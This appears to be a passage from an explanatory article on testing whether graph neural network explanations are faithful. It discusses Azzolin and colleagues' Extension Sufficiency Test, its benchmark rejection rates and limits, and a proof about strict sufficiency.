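Azzolin and colleagues' own test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), allows any combination of deletions outside the explanation. If R is the explanation of a graph G and f(G) is the network's prediction, then

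EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ that contain R and are contained in G,

where d measures the difference between two predictions. EST uses the largest difference instead of the average, so one deletion that changes the prediction counts even if most have no effect.

A graph usually has too many subgraphs to try them all, so in practice EST samples them. It keeps each node that is not in the explanation with a probability of one half, then does the same with the remaining edges. Its rejection rates in the benchmark ranged from 48% to 100% and were the highest or close to the highest in every setting.

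The rates near 50% mean that EST still accepted about half of the irrelevant explanations in some settings. For the coloured graphs, much of this is due to random sampling. With 30 blue and 20 red nodes, about 10% of random deletions leave blue without a majority, so 50 attempts will almost certainly find one. With 70 blue and 20 red nodes, the chance is below one in ten million per attempt, although deleting 50 blue nodes would remove the majority. For GSAT, raising the number of samples from 50 to 1,000 increased the rejection rate only from 49% to about 65%. Searching for damaging deletions should work better than sampling at random.

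A test that rejected every explanation would also reject all the unfaithful ones. To check whether EST does this, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to display all the relevant evidence, which was either every node of the majority colour or the whole digit and its surroundings. EST rejected only 1% of these explanations on the coloured graphs and 1% to 7% on the digits, which is good evidence that it can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

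The swap test rejected 76% to 93% of the same explanations on the coloured graphs. Whether these rejections are false alarms depends on the definition of sufficiency. Suppose an explanation names all 20 red nodes in a graph with 10 blue ones. Deleting anything outside the explanation cannot give blue a majority, but swapping in the rest of a larger graph could add 40 blue nodes.

Explanations that include real evidence but leave some out are harder to test. Azzolin and colleagues coloured two corners of each digit image to match its label, then trained networks to present only the digit as their explanation. Swapping the colours for those of another class reduced accuracy from about 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT, so the networks relied heavily on the hidden colours. EST did best overall but still missed about half of these explanations, rejecting 51% for SMGNN and 54% for GSAT.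 Fid− rejected 51% and 45%, and RFid− rejected 0% and 16%.

### Results after ordinary training

In the next experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained the same designs without tampering, using their usual losses and settings that favour small explanations. They then applied EST to the results.

| Rejected by EST (%) | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 59.3 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 0.0 |
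| SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 75.2 | 4.3 |
| DIR | 70.2 | too inaccurate | too inaccurate | 49.5 |

The contrast is clearest on the digit images. GSAT highlighted the digit and some background, and EST rejected 2.4% of its explanations. SMGNN highlighted background patches, and EST rejected 99.5%. SMGNN's accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 94.7% for GSAT, but that is still far higher than the background alone should allow. Two networks with the same general design, trained on the same images, can therefore differ greatly in how often their explanations show the evidence behind their predictions.

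On the short texts, SMGNN mostly highlighted emotional words such as "worst" and "preachy", and few of its explanations failed. DIR had to choose 10% of the words. It tended to pick the comma and full stop for negative texts and words like "and" or "of" for positive ones, yet it was 82.5% accurate. In three negative examples, DIR selected only the comma and full stop. EST rejected two of these explanations, while Fid− and RFid− accepted all three.

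GSAT's result on the texts was perfect for a different reason. It gave almost every word a relevance score close to 1, so its explanation was the whole text. EST had nothing outside the explanation to delete, so the prediction could not change. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that EST detects missing evidence but not redundant features. A low rejection rate is informative only if the explanations are also reasonably small.

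The other limit they state is that the test can reject faithful explanations. Deleting half of a graph's nodes may make it unlike the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. They accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve an unfaithful explanation than to reject a faithful one. The risk makes the results for molecules the hardest to interpret. The explanations often highlighted single carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen atoms, which reveal little about whether a molecule causes mutations, but random deletions also produce impossible molecules.

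Deleting nodes from the coloured graphs is less of a problem, because a graph with fewer nodes is still an ordinary example of the task. In one training run on these graphs, GSAT's explanation was a single red node for one label and a single blue node for the other. The network had to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, which a single node cannot show, even though its colour looks relevant. EST rejected 58.7% of these explanations, Fid− rejected 0.9%, and RFid− rejected none.

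### What strict sufficiency rules out

The strictest version of sufficiency requires f(x_S, z) = f(x) for all values z of the features outside S. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) call this strict sufficiency, and it gives a firmer result than any sampling test.

Now suppose that two inputs x and x′ have the same values for all the features in S, but the network gives them different predictions. Then S cannot be sufficient for either prediction:

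1. Keep the features in S as they are in x, and give all the others their values from x′.
2. Because x and x′ agree on S, the result is exactly x′.
3. If S were sufficient for the prediction on x, the network would have to give x′ the same prediction as x, but it does not.
4. The same argument with x and x′ exchanged shows that S isn't sufficient for the prediction on x′.

It follows that features common to all inputs can't be a strictly sufficient explanation, unless the network makes the same prediction for every input. The green and violet nodes appear in every coloured graph, so they can't be one. The lender's "application form complete" feature is 1 for every applicant, so it can't be the only reason for a refusal. The proof doesn't depend on the network's design, so it applies to weighted sums as well as to extractors.

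The argument also suggests that a swap test would be better if it copied the rest of the input from an example with a different prediction. If the test replaces everything except the violet node with the contents of a red-majority graph, the result is that red-majority graph, so the prediction has to change.

EST does not give the same guarantee, because it only deletes parts of the graph. Suppose a graph has 30 red nodes, no blue ones, and a green node that the network displays as its explanation. No deletion can make blue nodes outnumber red ones, so the green node passes even if EST tries every subgraph. But it fails strict sufficiency, because adding 31 blue nodes would change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues leave open whether a minimal explanation that passes the complete test can still be irrelevant, and this example suggests that it can.

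The proof holds only if z includes the values found in other real inputs, so it doesn't cover versions of sufficient subset training that let the other pixels change only slightly or replace them with a blank. A feature set can pass those weaker versions even if another real input with the same values for those features gets a different prediction.

Strict sufficiency is also demanding. It must hold even for combinations of values that never occur together, on which training may have left the network's behaviour arbitrary. It can also require very large explanations. If every coloured graph had a total of exactly 50 red and blue nodes, an explanation of a blue majority would have to name 26 blue ones, because with only 25 named, the other 25 could all be red.

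Adding features to a strictly sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the whole input is always strictly sufficient. Small explanations are even harder to find when a test counts small changes in the predicted probabilities as well as changes of class. Azzolin and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that perfectly faithful explanations are completely uninformative for ordinary graph networks that keep all differences between inputs. The proof does not apply to networks with a separate extractor and classifier, because these can discard part of the input before they predict.
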